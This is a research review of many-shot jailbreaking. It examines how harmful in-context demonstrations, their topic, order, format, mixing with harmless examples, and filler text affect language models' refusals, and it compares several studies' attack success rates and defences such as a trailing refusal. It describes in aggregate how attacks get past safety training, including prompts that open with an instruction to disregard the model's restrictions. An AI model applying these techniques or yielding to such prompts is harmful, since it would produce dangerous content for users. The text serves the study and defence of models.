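On the personality questions, K fell by more than half, which looks like slower learning. But K also fell by almost half on CREAK, so the drop may be a general effect of post-training, unrelated to safety. K is also only one part of the learning speed, and the ceilings changed too. On harmful requests, K more than doubled while the ceiling fell by half.

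The result for harmful requests is also the least reliable in the table. The team measured only the probability of a compliant opening phrase, not of a full answer, and the formula fitted these curves badly. For the post-trained model, the relative error was 0.19 on harmful requests, compared with at most 0.024 on the personality questions. The data support the claim that harmful examples still worked after post-training. They give weaker support to the claim that post-training changed only the prior, and they don't show whether that prior belongs to a task or to a character.

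### Reading a prompt as temporary training

The fine-tuning account begins with an observation by Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from earlier text, and a feed-forward layer then processes the result, first multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Examples in the prompt affect the feed-forward layer only through the output of the attention layer. Call that output A(x) when the model reads the question x alone, and A(C, x) when it reads the question after a context C. The feed-forward layer would produce the same result without the context if its weights were W + ΔW, where:

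ΔW = W·(A(C, x) − A(x))·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, if W is 2, A(x) is 1 and A(C, x) is 1.5, then ΔW is 2 × (1.5 − 1) = 1. With the context, the layer computes 2 × 1.5 = 3. Without the context, but with the weight changed to 2 + 1 = 3, it computes 3 × 1 = 3. The model's weights never change, but its output is the same as if they had.

Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version of the identity in a ten-layer transformer and found that the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. The identity is exact for any prompt, even one with no examples, and for any weights, even those of an untrained network. It therefore can't show by itself that a model is learning anything. The team also rewrote the changes as steps of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, in which each step adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error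 called the loss. They note that this follows from algebra alone, since any sequence of additive changes can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss.

The more substantial evidence comes from small transformers that learned to fit linear relationships between numbers. In these models, the implicit changes reduced the error about as fast as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and they pointed in similar directions. It is unclear how far this carries over to a large chat model reading harmful dialogues.

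Chen and colleagues apply the idea to many-shot jailbreaking. They take the weight changes from Dherin and colleagues and add a second argument about activations. In their notation, Z(x; θ) is the model's internal activation for a question x with weights θ, L_i is the loss on harmful example i, and η is the size of the training step:

Z(x; θ − (η/N)·Σ∇L_i) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/N)·Σ∇Z(x; θ)·∇L_i

This is a first-order expansion, in which a small change in the weights shifts the activation by an amount roughly proportional to the change. According to Chen and colleagues, it proves that processing N examples moves the model's internal state in the same direction as a training step on those examples would.

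The expansion does not prove this. Its left-hand side is defined as the activation after a real training step on the harmful examples, and the prompt does not appear in the formula. Chen and colleagues would have to show that a model with the examples in its prompt has the same activation as a model trained on them. Instead, they assume the equivalence they set out to prove by using the same symbol for both. The identity from Dherin and colleagues does not supply the missing proof, because its loss is not in general the loss on harmful answers.

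Another problem is that the formula averages the gradients over the N examples instead of adding them up, so with a fixed step size the predicted shift levels off as examples accumulate. Explaining why 256 examples work better than 32 requires a shift that keeps growing. A sum of gradients would grow, and Chen and colleagues use one in their formula for explicit fine-tuning. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the analysis is an approximation that does not capture every detail of the architecture.

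*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) uses the same expansion in a better justified way, because its method needs no claim about what a prompt does. The method calculates how a real training step on a few examples would shift a model's activations, then adds that shift directly, without changing the weights. Sharma and Trivedi also show that steering with a difference of average activations, as Bigelow and colleagues did, approximates a training step for one particular choice of loss. A steering vector can therefore count as a change of prior in the Bayesian account and as a small training step in the fine-tuning account. To that extent the two accounts are compatible, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

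Direct comparisons give less support to the idea that prompting a model with examples is equivalent to training it on them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two on ordinary language tasks in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and found that they changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The order of the examples also matters a lot in a prompt, while a training step on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. The researchers conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

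### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues designed and tested a defence based on their account. They reasoned that if harmful examples act like harmful training, a safe example should act like a corrective step. They added one fixed example, a question about getting around security checks followed by a short refusal, to the end of the prompt, after the attacker's final question. The table gives the attack success rate (the percentage of responses that an automated classifier judged unsafe) with 32 harmful demonstrations. AdvBench, like HarmBench, is a public set of harmful requests.

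| Model | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

The figures before the defence are slightly inconsistent, because elsewhere the paper reports Qwen's HarmBench rate as 22.0% at 32 demonstrations and 39.5% only at 256. The defence has a large effect either way, and it remained effective with up to 256 demonstrations. It had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems went from 78.1 to 77.8, and the model refused about as many harmless requests as before.

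The single refusal looks very good as a defence, but it is a much weaker test of the fine-tuning account. Chen and colleagues explain the result by adding two shifts in the activation at the attacker's question, a harmful one from the demonstrations and a corrective one from the refusal. But a language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the refusal, which comes after the question, cannot change the activation there. It must act at later positions, where the model begins its response.

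The position of the refusal also matters far more than a simple version of either account predicts. On HarmBench, the attack on Llama succeeded 58.0% of the time when the refusal came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. If the success rate is treated as the probability of the harmful concept in the Bayesian equation, the refusal lowers the log-odds of that concept by about 0.2 at the start, 0.9 in the middle and 3.7 at the end. The same example therefore has about sixteen times as much effect at the end as at the start, but the Bayesian equations above give it the same weight in every position, as does a training step on a whole batch.

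Chen and colleagues say that a refusal produces an unusually large corrective gradient because safety training concentrates refusals in a small region of the model's internal space. They did not measure this gradient, and its size alone would not explain why a refusal at the end has a different effect from one at the start. A simpler explanation is that the model gives extra weight to recent text, or continues the refusing style of the last assistant turn. Either explanation would hold whether the harmful demonstrations had taught a task or brought out a character.

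*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that adding a few examples to defensive prompts consistently made models in "think" mode, which write out their reasoning before answering, less safe. The results for other models depended more on the wording of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Examples tended to interfere more with task instructions than with statements about the assistant's identity. This is some evidence that models treat a description of who they are differently from a description of what to do, although the experiment tested defences and not how models learn from harmful examples.

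### Fine-tuning can also be narrow or broad

Ordinary fine-tuning on narrow data can cause emergent misalignment. So even if a prompt full of harmful dialogues has the same effect as training on them, the model may have learned more than a narrow task. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and treats character as a lasting disposition that a model can acquire through fine-tuning.

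So the fine-tuning account does not settle whether harmful demonstrations teach a task or bring out a persona, because it leaves open when training on them does each. It does predict that a model with harmful dialogues in its prompt and a copy trained on the same dialogues should behave alike on unrelated questions. If the trained copy became hostile on everyday questions and the prompted model did not, the two processes would differ in the respect that matters most here. Chen and colleagues did not make this comparison.

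The formula from Dherin and colleagues suggests a more direct measurement. The implicit weight change depends on the question, so a prompt can have a large effect on one question and almost none on another, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for every question. In their small models, they could replace many of these question-specific changes with one fixed change that also worked on new questions. Researchers could test whether this is possible in a chat model given a prompt full of harmful dialogues. If one fixed change reproduced the prompt's effect on harmful requests but didn't affect answers to harmless ones, that would suggest a narrow mapping or a general rule of compliance. If it also altered answers to harmless questions, as the prompt itself did, that would support the persona reading.

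## Whether compliance carries over to other harmful topics

In most of the experiments so far, the final question came from the same set as the demonstrations. Anil and colleagues also tested final questions on topics the demonstrations did not cover, because people who want dangerous information usually lack the knowledge to write demonstrations containing it. A jailbreak that worked only on the demonstrated topic would be of little use to them.

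The same test bears on what the model learns, since a change of topic should defeat a narrow mapping but not a compliant character.

### The topic-mismatch experiment

The team used the four categories of malicious requests from its main experiment, with about 2,500 requests in each. The final question was always about deception, and the demonstrations came from one of three sources:

- deception itself, which served as the baseline
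- discrimination only
- every category except deception

The prompts with every category except deception did about as well as the baseline. The prompts with only discrimination failed.

The discrimination examples were effective on their own topic, where 205 of them led Claude 2.0 to give harmful answers 68% of the time, close to the 73% for deception examples on deception.

Anil and colleagues say the pattern holds for most of the categories they tested, but their appendix repeats only the diverse test. They ran it on all four categories, each time leaving the final question's category out of the demonstrations. Compliance rose steadily with the number of demonstrations in all four, but in most it stayed below the same-topic baseline, so the full recovery on deception looks like a favourable case. The finding that narrow demonstrations fail therefore rests on one pair of topics in one model.

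That pair may also differ in more than topic. The paper prints one randomly chosen question and answer for each category. The deception answer is a numbered plan, while the discrimination answer is an essay defending a prejudice. If those samples are typical, a model shown a hundred discrimination essays had seen no examples of the kind of answer a deception question calls for. The categories also overlap. The printed answer on illegal goods and services involves forged documents and lying to victims, so the diverse prompts probably contained a fair amount of deception under other labels.

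### Earlier and parallel results

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that demonstrations need not match the topic of the request. The researchers paired 20 randomly chosen harmful requests from AdvBench with harmful answers, then put up to 20 of these pairs in front of other requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from two of the models they tested. The longest prompts did not fit in Llama 2's context window.

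| Demonstrations | GPT-4, AdvBench | GPT-4, HarmBench | Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | Llama 2 7B, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 38 |
| 10 | 46 | 32 | 58 | 50 |
| 20 | 81 | 65 | – | – |

The HarmBench columns are more useful here because those requests came from a different collection than the demonstrations, and compliance still carried over. However, Wei and colleagues did not control the topics, and a random draw from AdvBench covers several kinds of harm. Their prompts therefore resemble the diverse condition of the later experiment, and they had no narrow condition for comparison.

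The replication of the main jailbreaking experiment on HarmBench also tested the effect of topic. Anil and colleagues report in the main text that this replication confirmed the importance of diversity, but the appendix describes a different comparison. The standard prompts mixed demonstrations from all six HarmBench categories, while a variant took every demonstration from the same category as the final question. The same-category prompts did somewhat better, especially when short, though according to the paper the choice "neither makes nor breaks the attack."

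None of these prompts left out the final question's category, so the replication does not test carry-over directly. It does show that a matching topic helps a little. The categories with the lowest success rates also had the fewest distinct requests in HarmBench, and so the fewest examples in the mixed prompts. Anil and colleagues mention this as a reason not to treat low success as evidence of robustness. The pattern also fits the appendix result that carry-over from other topics is usually incomplete.

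### What the pattern rules out

Wei and colleagues offer a mathematical model that amounts to a single switch. It treats a language model as a mixture of a harmful way of responding, with a small weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. Each harmful answer in the prompt is more likely under the harmful mode than under the safe one, by at least Δ in log-probability. On these assumptions, the following number of demonstrations, k, is enough to bring the harmfulness of the model's answers (on a scale from 0 to 1) within ε of the harmful mode's:

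k ≥ (1/Δ)·(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

If λ is 1%, ε is 0.1 and Δ is 1, the right-hand side is 7.6, so eight demonstrations are enough. The formula has no term for topic, so eight essays defending prejudice should work as well as eight assorted harmful answers. The discrimination result contradicts this, because a single switch for compliance cannot be on for questions about discrimination and off for questions about deception.

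The baseline prompts, which contained only deception, were as repetitive as the discrimination prompts, and they worked. This weakens a possible defense of the single switch, that 200 examples on one topic partly repeat each other and so count for less. The discrimination prompts differed from the baseline in not covering the topic of the final question.

This counts against the idea that any harmful demonstration brings out the same compliant character, but not against personas in general. Several essays defending prejudice could bring out a bigot, who has no particular reason to help with a disinformation campaign. If the demonstrations were assorted harmful answers, they could instead bring out someone with few scruples about anything. On this version of the persona reading, the range of harmful requests the model complies with depends on how varied the demonstrations are.

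A strictly narrow mapping, in which the model learns only to answer questions on the demonstrated topics, doesn't explain why the diverse prompts worked on deception.

The demonstrations may still teach a looser version of the narrow mapping, in which the model complies to the extent that a new request resembles some of them. Diverse prompts would then work because they are likely to contain a demonstration similar to almost any question. This would explain why demonstrations from a matching category helped most in short HarmBench prompts, where a random mixture might contain nothing similar, and why carry-over was usually incomplete. Researchers could test this by varying the number of topics in the prompt while keeping the distance to the nearest demonstration the same, and checking whether compliance changes.

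The remaining possible explanation is that the model learns a rule, and that broader examples teach it a broader rule. This fits both parts of the deception result, and Bayesian reasoning gives a reason to expect it.

### A worked example

Suppose harmful requests fall into four equally common topics: violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods. The model initially gives a 50% probability to each of two rules. The narrow rule is "answer harmful requests about discrimination only", and the broad rule is "answer harmful requests on all four topics". At first, the speaker could also be the usual Assistant, but the example assumes that the harmful answers have already ruled this out.

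The result depends on how the model assumes the demonstration topics were chosen. If it treats them as a random sample of what the speaker is willing to answer, every demonstration would be about discrimination under the narrow rule, but only about one in four would be under the broad rule. Each discrimination example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by four. If the two rules start out equally likely, the probability of the broad rule after n such examples is 1/(1 + 4ⁿ).

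The other assumption is that the user chose the topics and the speaker only supplied the answers. Both rules then predict that the speaker will answer a question about discrimination, so examples of such answers do not favour either rule.

| Demonstrations | Broad rule, if topics reflect the speaker | Broad rule, if the user chose the topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 on discrimination | 20% | 50% |
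| 2 on discrimination | 6% | 50% |
| 4 on discrimination | 0.4% | 50% |
| 4, including one on violence | 100% | 100% |

The mixed set settles the question in favor of the broad rule under both assumptions, because the narrow rule predicts a refusal on violence and the prompt contains an answer. One example from a second topic is stronger evidence for the broad rule than any number of examples from the first.

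The two assumptions make different predictions for the narrow prompts. If the topics reflect the speaker, a prompt full of discrimination examples should make the model confident that the speaker helps only with discrimination, which matches the failure on deception. If the user chose the topics, the model should answer about half the deception questions. Matching the failure then requires a starting probability for the broad rule well below 50%, which safety training could plausibly produce.

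The first assumption, however, is hard to reconcile with the results for the diverse prompts, which never mentioned deception. A third rule, "answer everything except deception", gives each topic in such a prompt probability 1/3, against 1/4 under the broad rule, so every example multiplies its odds against the broad rule by 4/3. Those odds reach 32 to 1 after 12 examples and more than 10²⁵ to 1 after 205. A model reasoning strictly in this way would become surer with every example that the speaker refuses questions about deception, but in the experiment compliance rose with prompt length.

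The account would work if the model treated a rule with one odd exception as unlikely from the start and gave less weight to later examples, as the belief-dynamics equation does. If the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, 205 examples favour the rule with the exception by only about 60 to 1. A starting probability a thousand times lower than the broad rule's would easily outweigh that. With the same discounting, the discrimination-only rule is still ahead by hundreds of millions to one after 205 discrimination examples.

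Longer narrow prompts could show which assumption describes real models better. If the topics reflect the speaker, compliance on deception should stay low however many discrimination examples the prompt contains. If the user chose the topics, compliance on deception should rise as the default Assistant becomes less likely, then level off.

### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the design with a held-out topic on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest studies vary the topics of the demonstrations in other ways, and their results conflict.

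Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with demonstrations from one of six topics or from a mixture. They tested each kind of prompt on the same 50 harmful requests. The mixture had no consistent advantage over single topics. In Llama 3.1 70B, the longest mixed prompts succeeded on 85% of the requests, compared with 100% for crime examples and 98% each for cybersecurity and psychological harm.

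It is very unlikely that the 50 requests were all about crime, cybersecurity and psychological harm at once, so compliance must have carried over from narrow demonstrations to other topics. This conflicts with the failure on deception.

Examples about discrimination were the exception, succeeding on only 43% of the requests in Llama 3.1 70B, while examples about the other five topics succeeded on 78% to 100%. Discrimination was also the weakest topic in Qwen2.5-14B, at 32%, compared with 57% to 72% for the others. Anil and colleagues took their narrow demonstrations from discrimination, so those demonstrations may have failed partly because of the topic and not only because they were narrow. Repeating the experiment with examples about fraud or weapons, for instance, would help settle this.

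The comparison has a serious weakness because every prompt in the topic test began with an instruction to disregard the model's usual restrictions. That instruction may have led the model to comply on topics the demonstrations didn't cover. Harmless examples also raised compliance in this setup, so the test probably measures more than learning from harmful ones. The effect of prompt length was erratic. In Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate of mixed prompts rose to 49% with two examples, fell to zero with 16, and reached 85% only at 512. Three of the six main models hardly complied at all after the longest prompts.

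Kim and colleagues suggest another reason for the disagreement, though they did not test it. Their demonstrations came mostly from public datasets, while the earlier team generated new ones with a helpful-only model. If demonstrations work partly by showing a model harmful content it has not seen before, variety might matter more when the content is new.

Two other studies are closer to the original finding. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, report that drawing demonstrations from several topics still helped on Llama 3.1 8B, though they did not withhold the topic of the final question. Dai and Patel took their demonstrations from one dataset and their 1,404 test requests from three others, and in three of their four models compliance still rose with the share of harmful demonstrations. This shows carry-over between datasets on newer models, including Google's Gemma 4 from 2026. But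 all the datasets cover many kinds of harm, so, as in the AdvBench study, both the demonstrations and the test requests were broad.

### Why harmful targets are not enough

Every experiment in this section ends with a harmful request, so compliance on a new topic is equally consistent with a general rule, an obliging character and a malicious one. The broad rule in the worked example could be any of these without changing the calculation.

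The classifier that Anil and colleagues used also did not record whether a harmful answer was neutral, eager or cruel, which might have helped identify a persona. Even a perfect replication across many pairs of topics would therefore show how widely refusals decline, but not which persona, if any, the model had adopted.

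## What happens when the examples are harmless, mixed, reordered or reformatted

A harmful demonstration shows both that the assistant answers questions and that it answers questions it should refuse. Mixing ordinary helpful answers into the prompt separates these two lessons, which always appear together when every example is harmful. If a model learns only that the assistant answers, an exchange about cooking should teach that as effectively as an exchange about weapons.

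Dai and Patel ran this test in June 2026 and also varied the order of the examples and how each answer began. Their four models reacted to harmless examples in three different ways.

### Which examples count

Dai and Patel wrote their hypotheses in terms of two numbers, N_h for harmful examples in the prompt and N_b for harmless ones.

- **Total count.** Compliance depends only on N_h + N_b. The prompt teaches a general rule that the assistant complies, and every answered question supports it equally.
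- **Harmful count.** Compliance depends only on N_h. The model already answers harmless questions, so seeing more of them answered tells it nothing.
- **Joint count.** Both numbers matter, with different weights. Harmless examples could raise compliance, which the paper calls amplification, or lower it, which it calls dilution.

The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-4-31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI. The harmful examples came from a pool of 1,492 requests answered by a copy of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refuses. The harmless ones came mainly from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. Both kinds of example appeared as earlier turns in the conversation.

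For the final question, Dai and Patel used 1,404 harmful requests from three public test sets, asking each one twice with a new random choice of examples. The compliance rate is the share of responses that an automated classifier did not mark as refusals. This counts vague or useless answers as compliance, which probably helps explain why Llama complied with 34% of the requests without any examples.

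To test the total-count hypothesis, they held the total number of examples fixed, at six sizes from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. Under that hypothesis, compliance should stay the same as the harmful share changes. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every size. In GPT-OSS-20B, compliance hardly changed.

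They repeated this with two other sources of harmless examples, one with requests that sound dangerous but are not, and one with harmful requests rewritten into safe ones with the same sentence structure. Llama, OLMo and Gemma followed the same trend with both, so the models were responding to whether the request was harmful and not to its style or length.

That rules out the broadest version of the task reading, in which examples of any kind teach the model to "answer everything". Harmful examples could still teach a rule such as "answer even harmful requests", which harmless examples don't support.

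### What harmless examples did

The next experiment fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. Dai and Patel then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes/no outcome to several quantities:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

If the coefficient β₂ is zero, harmless examples make no difference and the harmful-count hypothesis holds. A positive β₂ means that harmless examples amplify the effect of the harmful ones, and a negative β₂ means that they dilute it.

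For Llama, β₂ is −0.178. With 31 harmless examples, log(31 + 1) is 3.47, and multiplying the two gives −0.62. The examples therefore multiply the odds of complying by e^(−0.62), or about 0.54. If Llama would have complied half the time without them, it would comply about 35% of the time with them. Because the formula uses a logarithm, each additional example has less effect, and 127 examples would lower the rate only to about 30%.

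| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Effect of 31 harmless examples on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

The GPT-OSS effect is statistically significant but very small. The regression pools about 42,000 responses, enough to detect even slight effects, and a 12% rise in the odds raises a model's compliance rate from about 10% to about 11%. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained the model against prompts full of harmful examples but not against mixtures, though they had no way to check this.

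In this experiment, the harmless examples always came first, then the harmful ones, then the question. So the drop in Llama and Gemma did not come from harmless text pushing the harmful examples further from the question.

### Why ordinary conversation might strengthen refusals

Dai and Patel suggest that in Llama and Gemma the harmless examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. This explanation has some support because the examples are general chat, which doesn't teach a model anything about safety.

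This result fits the persona reading less well than it seems to. A helpful answer counts against a malicious character but does not distinguish a compliant one from the default Assistant. The harmful examples show an assistant doing what a user asked, so on the persona reading they should bring out a compliant character. A defender of that reading can reply that the questions are evidence too, since people who ask ordinary questions are usually talking to the ordinary Assistant. The model would then be inferring what kind of conversation it is in, not only what kind of character is speaking.

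Harmless examples could weaken the attack without any change in persona. In the toy model that Anil and colleagues used to derive their power law, one component of the network averages what it finds across all the examples. Harmless examples would make up part of that average, reducing the weight of the harmful ones. If this explanation is right, meaningless question-and-answer pairs should weaken the attack about as much as helpful ones.

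A result in the appendix suggests that averaging doesn't fully explain Llama's behaviour. With 48 harmless and 16 harmful examples in the prompt, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. Averaging can shrink the effect of the harmful examples towards zero, but it can't push compliance below the rate with no examples. At least in Llama, ordinary conversation itself seems to push towards refusal.

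Familiarity could explain the dilution as well as a persona could. Developers teach refusal in ordinary chats, so a prompt full of them may resemble the conditions in which the model learned to refuse. Similarly, Anil and colleagues find that unusual speaker labels make their attack somewhat stronger, and suggest this may be because safety training never covered them. The two explanations are closely related, because the default Assistant is whatever conduct that training produced. Neither explains why OLMo and GPT-OSS showed no dilution.

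Dai and Patel tested dilution only with UltraChat. They used the dangerous-sounding requests and the safe rewrites only at fixed totals, where each added harmful example replaces a harmless one. So nobody knows yet whether answering a harmless question about, say, household chemicals would also make Llama more careful.

### The same model at three stages of training

The developers of OLMo publish versions of the model from partway through post-training, which lets researchers see when a behaviour appears. Dai and Patel repeated the harmless-example experiment on three versions. The first had only had supervised fine-tuning. The second had also had preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The third was the finished model, after a further round of reinforcement learning.

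| Stage of OLMo-3.1-32B | β₂ | Effect of 31 harmless examples on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | × 1.37 |
| After preference optimisation | −0.011 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| Finished model | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |

After supervised training alone, a run of helpful answers to innocent questions made OLMo more willing to answer harmful ones. Dai and Patel describe refusal at this stage as entangled with general cooperativeness. The harmless examples seem to give weak support to the general rule that "the assistant answers". Preference optimisation removed this effect, and the final training stage lowered compliance overall without bringing the effect back.

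The pre-trained model and the prompts were the same throughout, but what OLMo learned from harmless examples changed with its post-training. There may therefore be no fixed answer to what such a prompt teaches, since it would depend on which distinctions the model had already been trained to make. The evidence comes from a single family of models, and the experiment does not show which part of the preference data was responsible. The data may have contained many pairs about refusals, or the effect may come from the training method itself.

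### Order

In their simple forms, the mathematical accounts of learning from examples give an example the same weight wherever it appears. Dai and Patel tested this with 64 examples, half of them harmful, in five different orders. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance was highest when all the harmful examples came last, followed by alternating and random orders. It was lowest when they came in the middle or at the start, with nearly the same result for both.

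Putting the harmful examples last instead of first raised compliance by 35 percentage points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo. Order again made almost no difference in GPT-OSS. With only 16 harmful examples among the 64, Gemma complied 51% of the time when they came last and between 22% and 32% in every other order. Gemma complies 22% of the time with no examples, so in the least effective order the harmful examples had almost no effect.

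Both readings can fit this result if the model allows for a change of speaker or task partway through, because recent turns then best predict what comes next.

To estimate how steep the discount would have to be, we can assume each example counts for 0.8 times as much as the one after it and add up the weights of the 32 harmful examples.

| Position of the harmful examples | Combined weight |
|---|---|
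| Last | 5.0 |
| Alternating with harmless ones | 2.2 |
| In the middle | 0.14 |
| First | 0.004 |

This reproduces the ranking that Dai and Patel observed, including the near tie at the bottom. A weaker discount of 0.95 instead of 0.8 would not reproduce this pattern, because harmful examples in the middle would then count for more than twice as much as those at the start.

But the steep discount is hard to reconcile with the dilution result. Harmless examples that come before 32 harmful ones would have a combined weight of at most 0.004, so adding more of them should change almost nothing, yet it had an effect in Llama and Gemma. Distant harmless examples therefore seem to have an influence that distant harmful examples lack. A model may copy its most recent behaviour and also infer, from a longer stretch of the context, what sort of conversation it is in. Both readings would then explain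 part of the behaviour, but this is only a guess that fits two experiments.

### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Anil and colleagues tried two prompt defences on Claude 2.0 against a 205-example attack that succeeded 61% of the time. Adding 20 refusals cut the success rate to 54%, while adding a written warning cut it to 2%. Order probably also explains much of this difference, because the refusals came only at the start of the prompt and the warning came at both the start and the end. The pattern was much the same with shorter attacks.

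The refusals cut the odds of a harmful answer by about a quarter, while the warning divided them by about 75. The refusals' weak effect is unsurprising on any account that counts examples, because 20 refusals should do little against 205 harmful answers if each example carries roughly equal weight. The refusals were also poorly placed, since a single refusal at the very end of the prompt stopped most attacks in the study by Chen and colleagues.

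The warning's strong effect is harder to interpret. The warning stood next to the question, and it was an instruction, whereas the refusals were examples. It also appealed to the model's "core values" and told it to feel free to refuse. On the persona reading, the warning may have reminded the model who it was supposed to be. But a model that simply follows the latest instruction would behave the same way. Testing the warning only at the start, or a version that didn't mention values, would have separated these explanations, but Anil and colleagues did neither. They say they had not yet measured how much the warning harms performance in ordinary use.

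Harmless examples seem to reduce compliance more than refusals do. By the regression above, 20 harmless examples would multiply Llama's odds of complying by 0.58, compared with 0.75 for 20 refusals in Claude 2.0. This comparison is rough because the models differ and Llama faced at most 32 harmful examples. Dai and Patel mention harmless examples as a possible defence but leave the idea for later work. A developer would have to test it on each model, since the same examples had no effect on OLMo and very slightly weakened GPT-OSS-20B's resistance.

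### Copying the format without complying

If compliance is one more pattern that a model copies from its prompt, it should appear together with the other patterns the model copies. Dai and Patel tested this by giving every answer in the examples the same opening. In one version the opening was a neutral label, "Answer:", and in another it was a cheerful sentence agreeing to help. They then recorded separately whether the model's response to the harmful question began the same way and whether it complied.

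Llama copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had learned from the examples even when it refused. As the share of harmful examples rose from a quarter to three quarters, it kept copying the label 86% to 92% of the time, while its compliance rate rose from 10.5 points below the rate with no examples to 17 points above it.

Gemma did the opposite. It almost never used the opening from the examples when it refused. The cheerful sentence appeared in 0.1% of its refusals and 52.1% of its compliant responses. Dai and Patel interpret this as refusal overriding everything the prompt has taught. GPT-OSS-20B also dropped the format, answering harmful questions with a standard refusal. OLMo fell in between, using the cheerful sentence in 15% to 18% of its refusals and 54% to 70% of its compliant answers.

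These results weaken the claim that models learn from harmful and harmless examples by the same mechanism, at least in its simple form, where answering a harmful request is a pattern like any other. In Llama, copying the label and complying respond to different features of the prompt. A less interesting explanation for part of the gap is that copying the label doesn't commit the model to complying, since it can write "Answer:" and then refuse.

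The cheerful sentence fits that explanation less well, because Llama also used it in 51.5% of its refusals, promising to help before it refused. Arora and colleagues used the probability of a compliant opening phrase to fit their curves for the same model's behaviour on harmful requests. Such a phrase is a poor sign of what follows, so part of the curve may have tracked the copying of an opening.

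The sentence also raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel think it may have made Gemma more suspicious, or disturbed the way Gemma normally phrases a compliant answer. If demonstrations bring out a persona, an eager assistant should be strong evidence of an obliging character, and the effect should go in the same direction in every model. A 20-point drop is just as strange if demonstrations teach a task, because the sentence is then a detail of layout. The models' safety training seems to have made them sensitive to different things.

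When Anil and colleagues changed the speaker labels, the starting point of the curve moved but its slope did not. Their explanation, in an appendix, is that the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels as the number of examples grew. The model inferred from the conversation which speaker was the assistant, so unfamiliar labels are only a temporary obstacle, and the examples still count as the assistant's own replies. The next section covers the different case in which the same text is not presented as the assistant's replies.

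### Filler text that weakened refusals

In May 2025, Kim and colleagues reported findings that seem to contradict the dilution result. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless questions and answers, essays by Paul Graham, or meaningless "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. Harmless material, including the meaningless text, often weakened refusals more than harmful examples did.

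The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that Llama 3.1 70B answered. "Meaningless" means placeholder text arranged as questions and answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Harmful | Harmless | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 47 | 83 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 90 | 61 |
| 128 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 85 | 33 | 76 |

Neither reading predicts this, because placeholder text sets no task that leads to harmful answers and contains no evidence of anyone's character. The hypotheses of Dai and Patel don't cover it either, since continuous filler contains no examples of compliance. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor, and that long prompts expose a weakness in how models process them.

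In one comparison, the prompt filled the whole 128,000 tokens with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88%, 85% and 80% of the questions respectively, so a sixteenfold change in the number of examples made little difference. This counts against any formula that depends only on the number of examples, although a long example also contains more harmful text and may be stronger evidence for the model.

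Length alone can't explain this, however. At the full 128,000 tokens, the same model answered 95% of the questions after continuous placeholder text and 15% after the essays. A single harmless example, a few hundred tokens long, raised the share it answered from 3% to 83%. The erratic effect of prompt length in the topic test does not look like a steady weakening either.

The most likely cause is the instruction to ignore the usual restrictions, which opened these prompts as well as those in the topic test. The instruction alone hardly worked on Llama 3.1 70B, but the added text may have made the model more inclined to obey it. A comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with this. Kim and colleagues found that the base model was more vulnerable than the tuned one to harmful examples, but only the tuned model was vulnerable to harmless ones.

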